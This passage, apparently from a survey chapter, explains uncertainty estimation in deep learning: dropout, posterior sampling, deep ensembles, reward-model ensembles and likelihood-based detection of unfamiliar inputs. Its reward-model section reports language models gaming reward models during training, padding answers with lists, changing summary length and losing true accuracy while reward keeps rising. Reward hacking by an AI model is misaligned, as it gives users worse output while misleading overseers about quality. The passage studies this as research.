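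The problem appears even in a model with a single weight and no duplicated data. Suppose the weight estimates a length from N readings that average 2, each with a noise variance of 1, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/(N + 1). With dropout, the weight is m with probability p and zero otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p)m². A formula in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the best m as 2N/(N + 1). With p = 0.9, the variances are as follows.

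| Readings | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.353 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.360 |

After 10,000 readings, the true standard deviation is 0.01, but dropout still gives 0.6. The variance even rises slightly, because m grows towards 2.

This matters most for an agent that uses uncertainty to decide what to explore. Gal and Ghahramani trained such an agent in a simple simulated world. It reached a given reward in 25 batches, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasionally moving at random. But the first agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to the fact that it was still making random choices.

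Deep networks don't behave exactly like the one-weight model. Kendall and Gal kept their dropout rate at 20%, and epistemic variance still fell by nearly two-thirds when they trained on four times as many images. New images, unlike duplicates, can train a network to give similar answers under different masks. So the objection is best read as showing that nothing makes the variance fall at the right rate, or all the way to zero.

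One reply is to tune the dropout rate. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, the rate can be part of q, and *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that the best rate goes to zero as data become unlimited. Trying many rates takes a lot of compute for large networks, and an agent that keeps collecting data would have to retrain each time. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) therefore learns the rate during training. It replaces the on-or-off masks with values between 0 and 1, mostly close to one end or the other, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate. The loss includes a term that pushes the rate towards 50%, whose influence shrinks as the dataset grows.

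In a test with artificial data, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 50% with ten examples to between 20% and 40% with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. The rates also fell as an agent that balanced a pole on a cart gathered experience, though it earned about the same reward as one with a fixed rate of 10%. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rates eventually improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 50% scored better on the variational objective than no dropout, although no dropout gave better predictions on test data.

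The shape of q causes a separate problem. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Monte Carlo dropout can't always be confident on two separate clusters of data and less confident in the gap between them. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that deep networks have less need for a complicated q, because depth can make up for a simple one. It still recommends extreme caution before using these uncertainty measures for any critical decision.

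### Bayesian methods at large scale

The main argument against Bayesian deep learning is still the computation it requires. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis, states that maximum likelihood training, which finds a single setting of the weights, scales to modern networks and datasets while Bayesian inference does not. It adds that nobody can choose an informative prior for weights whose individual effects have no clear meaning. It proposes adding Bayesian methods to networks already trained in the ordinary way.

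Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue instead that researchers should stop refining simple approximations, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and sample from the posterior directly. A sampler moves through the possible weights in small random steps designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the network averages its predictions over the weights visited. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it now takes about as long as training if the sampler starts from a trained network.

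Their evidence comes from small and medium-sized models. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with 11 million weights had a log-likelihood of −0.26 with sampling, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. Accuracy was 91% with sampling and 90% for the ensemble. The largest example is the 8-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3, in which they sampled 218 million weights. Its AUROC for detecting foreign inputs was 95%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its loss on English text was slightly worse.

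Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that only crude approximations are feasible for models with billions of weights, and they recommend working on medium-sized models instead. They expect sampling to scale further, but a developer who keeps 100 samples must store 100 sets of weights and run the model 100 times for each prediction. They therefore list compressing the samples into something that takes less compute to run as one of the two main remaining problems. The other is exploring enough of the posterior.

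## Deep ensembles as the simpler rival

Another way to obtain several plausible sets of weights is to train the same network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) of DeepMind proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They noted that Monte Carlo dropout already resembles an ensemble whose members share weights. They found this interpretation more plausible than the Bayesian one when the dropout rate isn't tuned to the data, and it led them to try networks that share no weights.

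### Training the same design five times

Each network in a deep ensemble outputs a probability distribution and uses a proper scoring rule, such as the usual negative log likelihood, as its loss. A network that predicts a number outputs a mean and a variance, as in Kendall and Gal's method. Developers train about five such networks on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel.

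The recipe also includes adversarial training as an optional step. For each training example, it adds a copy shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss, which makes predictions change more smoothly around the data. This helped on handwritten digits but made little difference elsewhere, and later work on ensembles often omits it.

A classifier ensemble averages its members' probabilities. A regression ensemble's mean is the average of its members' means, and its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Kendall and Gal used the same sum for dropout runs.

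Suppose five networks have learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, and someone gives them an X-ray of an adult.

| X-ray | Predicted ages | Variance from each network | Ensemble mean | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 1 | 10 | 1.02 |
| Adult | 11, 12, 15, 17, 20 | 1 | 15 | 11.8 |

Each network alone would give a standard deviation of one year for both X-rays. The ensemble gives 1.0 years for the child and 3.4 for the adult, so a developer could set an alarm threshold between the two. But if the adult is 40, the ensemble's estimate of 15 is still wrong by more than seven standard deviations. The five networks were trained on X-rays of children, so their estimates are all far too low.

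### Tests against dropout

A common way to estimate uncertainty was to train several networks on squared error and measure the spread of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this method on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. It did worse than a single network trained to predict its own variance, and an ensemble of five such networks did better still, especially far from the data. On a larger dataset of songs and their release years, the first method's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

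They also repeated the ten regression tests that Gal and Ghahramani had used for dropout. The table shows four of them, and lower is better in every column. NLL is the negative log likelihood. The single network also predicts its own variance.

| Dataset | Error, dropout | Error, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, single network | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
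| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy use | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Ensembles had a lower NLL than dropout on eight of the ten datasets but a higher error on eight, though many of the differences were small. The researchers attribute the higher error to training on likelihood instead of squared error. On the energy dataset, a single network with a learned variance achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement over dropout, which suggests that ensembling explains only part of the improvement.

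To test unknown classes, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. Dropout gave almost certain predictions for some letters. The ensemble's predictions became more uncertain as the researchers added networks, and its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The same pattern appeared when they showed photographs of objects to networks trained on house numbers. When they mixed digits with letters and kept only the high-confidence predictions, many of dropout's were still wrong, while the ensemble's were much more accurate. They present these results as plots and give no AUROC.

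On ImageNet, they measured the effect of ensemble size.

| Networks | Classification error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Error fell by about three percentage points when the ensemble grew from one network to five, and by less than half a point when it grew from five to ten. Computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that five is still a common choice.

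### Why random starts are enough

Older ensembles often used the bootstrap, which gives each member its own resampled dataset, and *Concrete Problems* had suggested the same for neural networks. The bootstrap draws N examples at random from a dataset of N, putting each one back before the next draw. The chance of never drawing a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows, so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Deep networks usually benefit from more data, and in the DeepMind experiments resampling made the results worse.

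Resampling is useful when every member would otherwise learn the same thing. But neural networks have many different solutions with similarly low loss, and the random start helps determine which one training finds. To measure how different these solutions are, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, showed them images of house numbers, and calculated the disagreement term used for epistemic uncertainty. It was 0.384 for networks from separate random starts, 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run, and 0.034 for networks drawn from a simple bell curve around one solution.

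"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" describes the loss as a landscape with many valleys. Monte Carlo dropout and most variational methods explore one valley, where predictions stay similar even when the weights vary a good deal. The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and end up in different valleys, so their predictions differ more. They were more varied than even the networks produced by a sampler designed to move between valleys. This variety may explain why ensembles did well in the 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods on corrupted images.

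### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and spreads probability across settings only until the data identify the correct one. An ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help even if none of them is correct.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) reply that this distinction applies to other kinds of ensemble. The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one dataset, so with enough data they would settle on the same answer, as a Bayesian average does. They also argue that Bayesian inference here aims for an accurate averaged prediction, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. A sample from a new valley of the loss landscape can add much more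 to the average than a second sample from the same valley.

They tested this on a small regression problem where 200 sampling chains gave a nearly exact Bayesian answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. They then combined the two approaches by fitting a bell curve around each member's solution and drawing 20 networks from each curve. This adds no training time but increases the computation needed for each prediction.

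Their argument supports calling ensembles an approximation to Bayesian averaging, but it doesn't show how good the approximation is on a large network. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Wild and colleagues established a more rigorous link in 2023, but ensembles still lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

### One larger network instead

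Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement between an ensemble's members does anything that a single larger network can't. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this measure, as with entropy, an ensemble's uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement, which here is the variance of their predictions.

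Suppose five classifiers of cats, dogs and horses are given a picture of a teapot. Each assigns 95% probability to its top class, which is cat for two of them, dog for two and horse for one. The members' average uncertainty is 0.10. The ensemble's averaged probabilities are 39.5%, 39.5% and 21%, so its uncertainty is 0.64, and the remaining 0.55 (after rounding) comes from disagreement. If disagreement were a separate warning of unfamiliar data, cases like this should be more common on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

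Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed nearly as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones when the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but so was the uncertainty of the individual networks. The researchers show that exact Bayesian inference would give more variance on unfamiliar data even after adjusting for that uncertainty, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

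They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of the test set. The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across many other models, an ensemble was as accurate on shifted data as would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary data. This held even when the ensemble mixed different architectures.

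The shifted datasets in these experiments all contained known classes, so the results don't show how ensembles compare with larger networks on inputs from new classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because a single model that matches an ensemble can be hard to train.

### Ensembles of reward models

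Ensembles are also used in language-model training, where the distribution shift is of a different kind. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. As the language model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Eventually the predicted reward may keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

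Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with five reward models trained from different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the rewards: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the following example, one of the five models gives answer B too high a reward, and the variance is multiplied by one half.

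| Answer | Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The mean selects B, while the two cautious rules select A.

The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of people to measure "true" quality cheaply. They also reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. When they generated up to 12,500 answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

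Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Reward models normally start from a pretrained language model, so ensemble members that differ only in their later training still have much in common. The researchers therefore pretrained five models with different seeds and built reward models on each. They then generated many candidate summaries of each Reddit post and chose the one with the highest reward. The chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained members.

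Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as several small output layers on one shared network, but these lack some of the independence that helped in the Google experiments.

### Errors that every member shares

Even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't stop several kinds of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that after training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality. When rewarded for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details contains fewer mistakes. All the reward models gave these outputs high rewards, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that training moves a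 language model's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, as the five networks did when they underestimated the adult's age.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in mathematical terms. If J reward models or judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

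σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, five judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent judges would. A hundred judges reduce it as much as 1.98 independent ones would, and this equivalent number never exceeds two, however many judges are added.

They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if lists really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answers. The same limit applies to a more favourable result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward if the ensemble's average is close enough to it. Adding more models doesn't bring the average closer to the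 true reward if they all make the same mistake.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different model families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise.

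Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced a shared error to a handful of training examples. They trained two language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", using other language models as judges. Strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three in the comparison also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former capitals in the training data. After training with the majority vote, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with a single strict judge.

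Yue and Vance then removed the judges. They sampled each model's answers many times before training, then rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer, or for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and the models abstained on only about one in ten of the capitals they had known.

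## Generative models that find foreign images more likely than their own

Softmax confidence, dropout and classifier ensembles are all ways to detect foreign inputs from the output of a network trained for another task, and that network may discard the evidence that an input is foreign. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel, and so would be confident about any image with a normal first pixel.

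A generative model avoids this problem because it describes the inputs themselves. Bishop's 1994 novelty detector used such a model to reject inputs from regions with little training data. By 2018, generative models were good enough to make this approach look practical for photographs, and it needed no class labels. But in October 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images.

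### A gap of 3,300 bits

Nalisnick and colleagues tested three kinds of model that assign a density, or likelihood, to an image. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an estimate of the likelihood. Glow is a flow, a model that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps so that these numbers resemble draws from a standard bell curve.

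Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension,

−log₂ p(x) / D,

where p(x) is the density of image x and D is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. It is also roughly the number of bits per value that a compression program based on the model would need. CIFAR-10 photographs and the house numbers, from a dataset called SVHN, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072. These are the results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

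| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Under the model, the average CIFAR-10 test image would take 10,641 bits to store and the average house number 7,339. The difference of about 3,300 bits per image, or 1.075 bits per dimension, corresponds to a density ratio of roughly 10^994.

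A detector that flags low likelihoods therefore does far worse than guessing. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured an AUROC of 8% for house numbers with a similar Glow model. Reversing the score would raise this to 92%, but the reversed detector would rank noise as more normal than every photograph.

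The same thing happened with other datasets. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing pictures but only 1.833 for handwritten digits. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same result when trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

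The effect isn't symmetric, and this was the main clue to an explanation. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on digits gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

### How a flow computes density

A flow f turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x). The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

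log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the density of z under the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. For example, if adult heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, then f(x) = (x − 170)/10 turns them into a standard bell curve, which has a density of 0.40 at its centre. The function f compresses ten centimetres into one unit, so the density at 170 cm is a tenth of that, or 0.04 per centimetre.

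The function f in this example compresses every region equally, but Glow's function can stretch some regions more than others. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had a slightly lower first term than CIFAR-10 images but a much higher volume term. To test whether the volume term was responsible, they trained a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image. House numbers still had a higher likelihood than the training photographs, so unequal stretching can't be the whole explanation.

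### A narrow dataset inside a wide one

Nalisnick and colleagues then approximated log p(x) near the average image x₀ by a quadratic curve. Suppose the training data p\* and the foreign data q have the same average image. When log p is averaged over each dataset, the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_q − Σ_p\*)],

where C is the curvature of log p at x₀ and each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the pixels vary and how they vary together. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If log p curves downwards, as a bell curve's does, C is negative and the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood.

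The house numbers in SVHN have about the same average pixel values as the images in CIFAR-10 but less variance, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. Summed over all pixels, the variance of the three colour channels is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume Glow, the formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's weights. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood, as the explanation predicts.

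The same calculation in one dimension shows that even a perfect model can behave this way. Suppose the training data are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Its log density is a constant minus x²/8. The average of x²/8 is 0.5 for the training data and 0.125 for foreign data with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the foreign data's average log density is higher by 0.375. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference grows to 1,152. If the model had instead learned the data with a variance of 1, its log density would be a constant minus x²/2, and the data with a variance of 4 would score lower by an average of 1.5 per dimension, which matches the asymmetry.

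*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) discusses the problem in terms of entropy. For a perfect model, the difference in average log density is exactly

H(p\*) − H(q) − KL(q ‖ p\*),

where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Foreign data get a higher likelihood whenever they are simpler than the training data by more than the two distributions differ. In the one-dimensional example, the entropies differ by 0.69 and the divergence is 0.32, which leaves 0.375 after rounding. Better training can't remove this effect.

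Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, dispute that lower variance explains why generative models assign high likelihoods to house numbers. A ball in the hole of a ring can have the same mean as the ring and less variance in every direction without overlapping it. Just and Ghosal also fitted a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) that included the correlations between pixels to CIFAR-10. Its average log density was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,000 for house numbers, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 100%.

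This is a serious counterexample. The log density of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, so the curvature formula is exact for it. The opposite result must come from Nalisnick and colleagues' additional assumptions that the datasets have equal means and that pixels vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, and a Gaussian that includes these correlations can assign much lower density to images whose pixels are correlated differently.

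Just and Ghosal had less success with clothing and digits, where a higher likelihood for new clothing images did not mean better detection. MAF and BNAF are two other flow designs.

| Model trained on clothing | Average log density, new clothing | AUROC, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 87% |
| MAF, 5 steps | 613 | 92% |
| MAF, 10 steps | 1,749 | 74% |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 50% |

### The densest point in a Gaussian

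CIFAR-10 models assign such high density to house numbers, yet they don't generate pictures of them. A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how this is possible. Suppose a model generates 784-pixel images in which each pixel varies independently around medium grey with a standard deviation of one unit. The plain grey image has the highest density, but the model almost never produces anything close to it, because nearly all its samples lie about √784 = 28 units away and look like noise.

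Volume grows with distance from the centre faster than density falls. A thin shell at 28 units has 2^783, or about 10^236, times the volume of an equally thin shell at 14 units. The density at 28 units is lower, but only by a factor of 10^128, so the model is far more likely to produce an image from the outer shell.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether images belong to the typical set, where a model's samples almost always lie. A batch of M images x₁ to x_M passes the test if

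| −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the model's entropy, estimated by the average of −log p over the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches from held-out normal images and measured how far the averages varied by chance. The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. A large batch of house numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension would fail, because the training average is 3.386.

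The test detected several of the foreign datasets that a plain likelihood threshold had missed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. It can't detect foreign images that have a typical likelihood, and it works less well on single images, whose likelihoods vary more than batch averages. In a comparison in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), a typicality test on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 71% for house numbers and 47% for celebrity faces.

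### An ensemble that should not have worked

Choi and colleagues, who had found the house-number problem independently, tried ensembles. They trained five Glow models from different random starts and scored each image by

average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

a quantity known as the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). The variance penalises images on which the models disagree, as in one of the rules that Coste and colleagues later used for reward models. For house numbers, the AUROC rose from 7.5% to 100%.

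Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. In a simulation with Gaussians, it was highest at the centre, just as likelihood is, so it should have had the same trouble with atypical images. They also tried measuring how far an image's z lay from the shell where typical samples should be, but this more principled score reached only 74% for house numbers and 23% for celebrity faces. WAIC may have worked because the five models disagreed more about foreign images. It didn't help with all unfamiliar images, though, and stayed at about 50% for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs.

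Later results were much weaker. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of only 22% for digits, using WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models trained on clothing. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, WAIC's AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers was 76%.

### Density depends on the coordinates

In 2020 Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection that would apply even to a perfect model. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Changing a length from centimetres to metres multiplies every density by 100 and preserves their ranking, but other changes of coordinates can reverse the ranking.

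Suppose an image has one pixel, whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with density 1.5√x. Someone could equally well record the brightness as y = x², since each value of x corresponds to exactly one value of y. The change-of-variables formula gives y a density of 0.75/√x.

| Pixel | Density in terms of x | Density in terms of y |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, x = 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Bright, x = 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.79 |

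The bright pixel has three times the density of the dark one on the first scale and a third of its density on the second, although the images and their probabilities are the same. A detector that flags the lowest densities would therefore flag dark pixels on the first scale and bright pixels on the second. Anyone who uses such a detector assumes that the chosen coordinates, usually raw pixel values, are the right ones for judging anomalies.

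The typicality test has the same weakness. The ratio of two densities avoids it, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels. Fixes that compare the model with a second one share this advantage, but their results depend on the choice of second model.

### Comparing likelihoods with a second model

Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background and a meaningful part, and that the background can dominate the likelihood. In their clothing model, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Digits have large black backgrounds, so they score well. The researchers trained a second model on copies of the training images with some of the pixels randomly replaced, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the meaningful structure but keeps the general statistics. The score is

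log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels out. For digits, the AUROC rose from 9% to 99%.

They also tested the method on bacterial DNA, a more practical problem because biologists keep discovering new bacteria. The training set contained ten classes known before 2011, and the foreign test set contained 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 63% to 76%, compared with 70% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. The scores of known and foreign bacteria still overlapped much more than the scores in the image tests did.

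Serrà and colleagues blame the complexity of the image. They started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. Across their datasets, an image's likelihood also had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with its size after ordinary lossless compression. They therefore subtract the compressed size L(x), measured in bits per dimension:

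S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x).

A higher score means a more foreign image. Suppose the model encodes a photograph in 3.4 bits and a house number in 2.4, while the compressor uses 4.5 and 2.9. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives −1.1 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now counts as more foreign. A compressor is in effect a general-purpose model with p₀(x) = 2^(−DL(x)), so this score is also a likelihood ratio, and it requires no second round of training.

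The following table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers in the original papers and in the 2026 comparison. The 2026 comparison tested input complexity on a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model.

| Repair | Plain likelihood | With repair | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (WAIC) | 7.5% | 100% | 76% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5% | 93% | Not tested |
| Input complexity | 8.3% | 95% | 54% |

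Images of house numbers became the standard test for these repairs, but a repair that works on them may not work on other images. When Serrà and colleagues used PixelCNN++, their correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs only from 52.6% to 53.5%, and it lowered the AUROC for small ImageNet photographs from 64% to 59%. Ren and colleagues used other foreign images to choose their settings, but developers may not have examples of the inputs they most need to detect.

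In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that likelihood ratios can be very sensitive to brightness. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used celebrity faces as the foreign images. They trained the second model in each ratio on images with either random pixels or blur.

| Brightness of the faces | AUROC, random pixels | AUROC, blur |
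|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times normal | 1% | 94% |
| Normal | 33% | 46% |
| 1.8 times normal | 87% | 0.4% |

Each version worked well at one extreme and failed almost completely at the other. Another fix is Outlier Exposure, which trains the model on real outliers.

### What flows learn about images

Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that the design of flows is partly responsible. They found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images, little of which is specific to the training set. Smooth areas and clean edges, for example, are as predictable in a house number as in a photograph of a ship. Changing the flow's layers to make it rely more on an image's overall content improved detection. They also found that the properties that help flows generate realistic images can make them worse at detection.

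*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) notes that this generalisation, which looks like a failure in a detector, is useful for compression. A model that gives foreign images a high likelihood can compress them efficiently.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to the bell curve at the end of the flow as a cause. The curve has one peak, whereas a set of clothing pictures has separate clusters for shoes, trousers and so on. Because a flow is continuous, it can't split one peak into separate clusters without leaving some density between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points between the clusters had an average log density of −4.9, compared with −3.3 for the training data. With a two-peaked curve instead, the average between the clusters fell to −40.

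They then trained Glow on pictures of trousers and trainers. The average log density of digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680 when the model had two peaks instead of one. But a one-peak model trained only on trousers, a single type of clothing, still had the problem, so the mismatch between peaks and clusters can't be the only cause.

### A flaw in the house-number dataset

Part of the original gap may come from SVHN itself. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) compared SVHN's official training and test sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a pretrained network extracts. The distance was 3.3 between two random parts of the training set, but 16.7 between the training and test sets. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

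The SVHN test images seem to come from a simpler mix of the same kinds of picture as the training images. A VAE and a diffusion model trained on SVHN gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. Shuffling the two sets together and splitting them again reversed this. The mismatch hardly affected classifiers, which may be why nobody had noticed it earlier.

Nalisnick and colleagues took their house-number images from the test set, so the mismatch probably made the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension somewhat larger. The mismatch can't explain why models trained on clothing assign higher likelihood to digits, or why plain grey images get the highest likelihood of all.

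### Diffusion models

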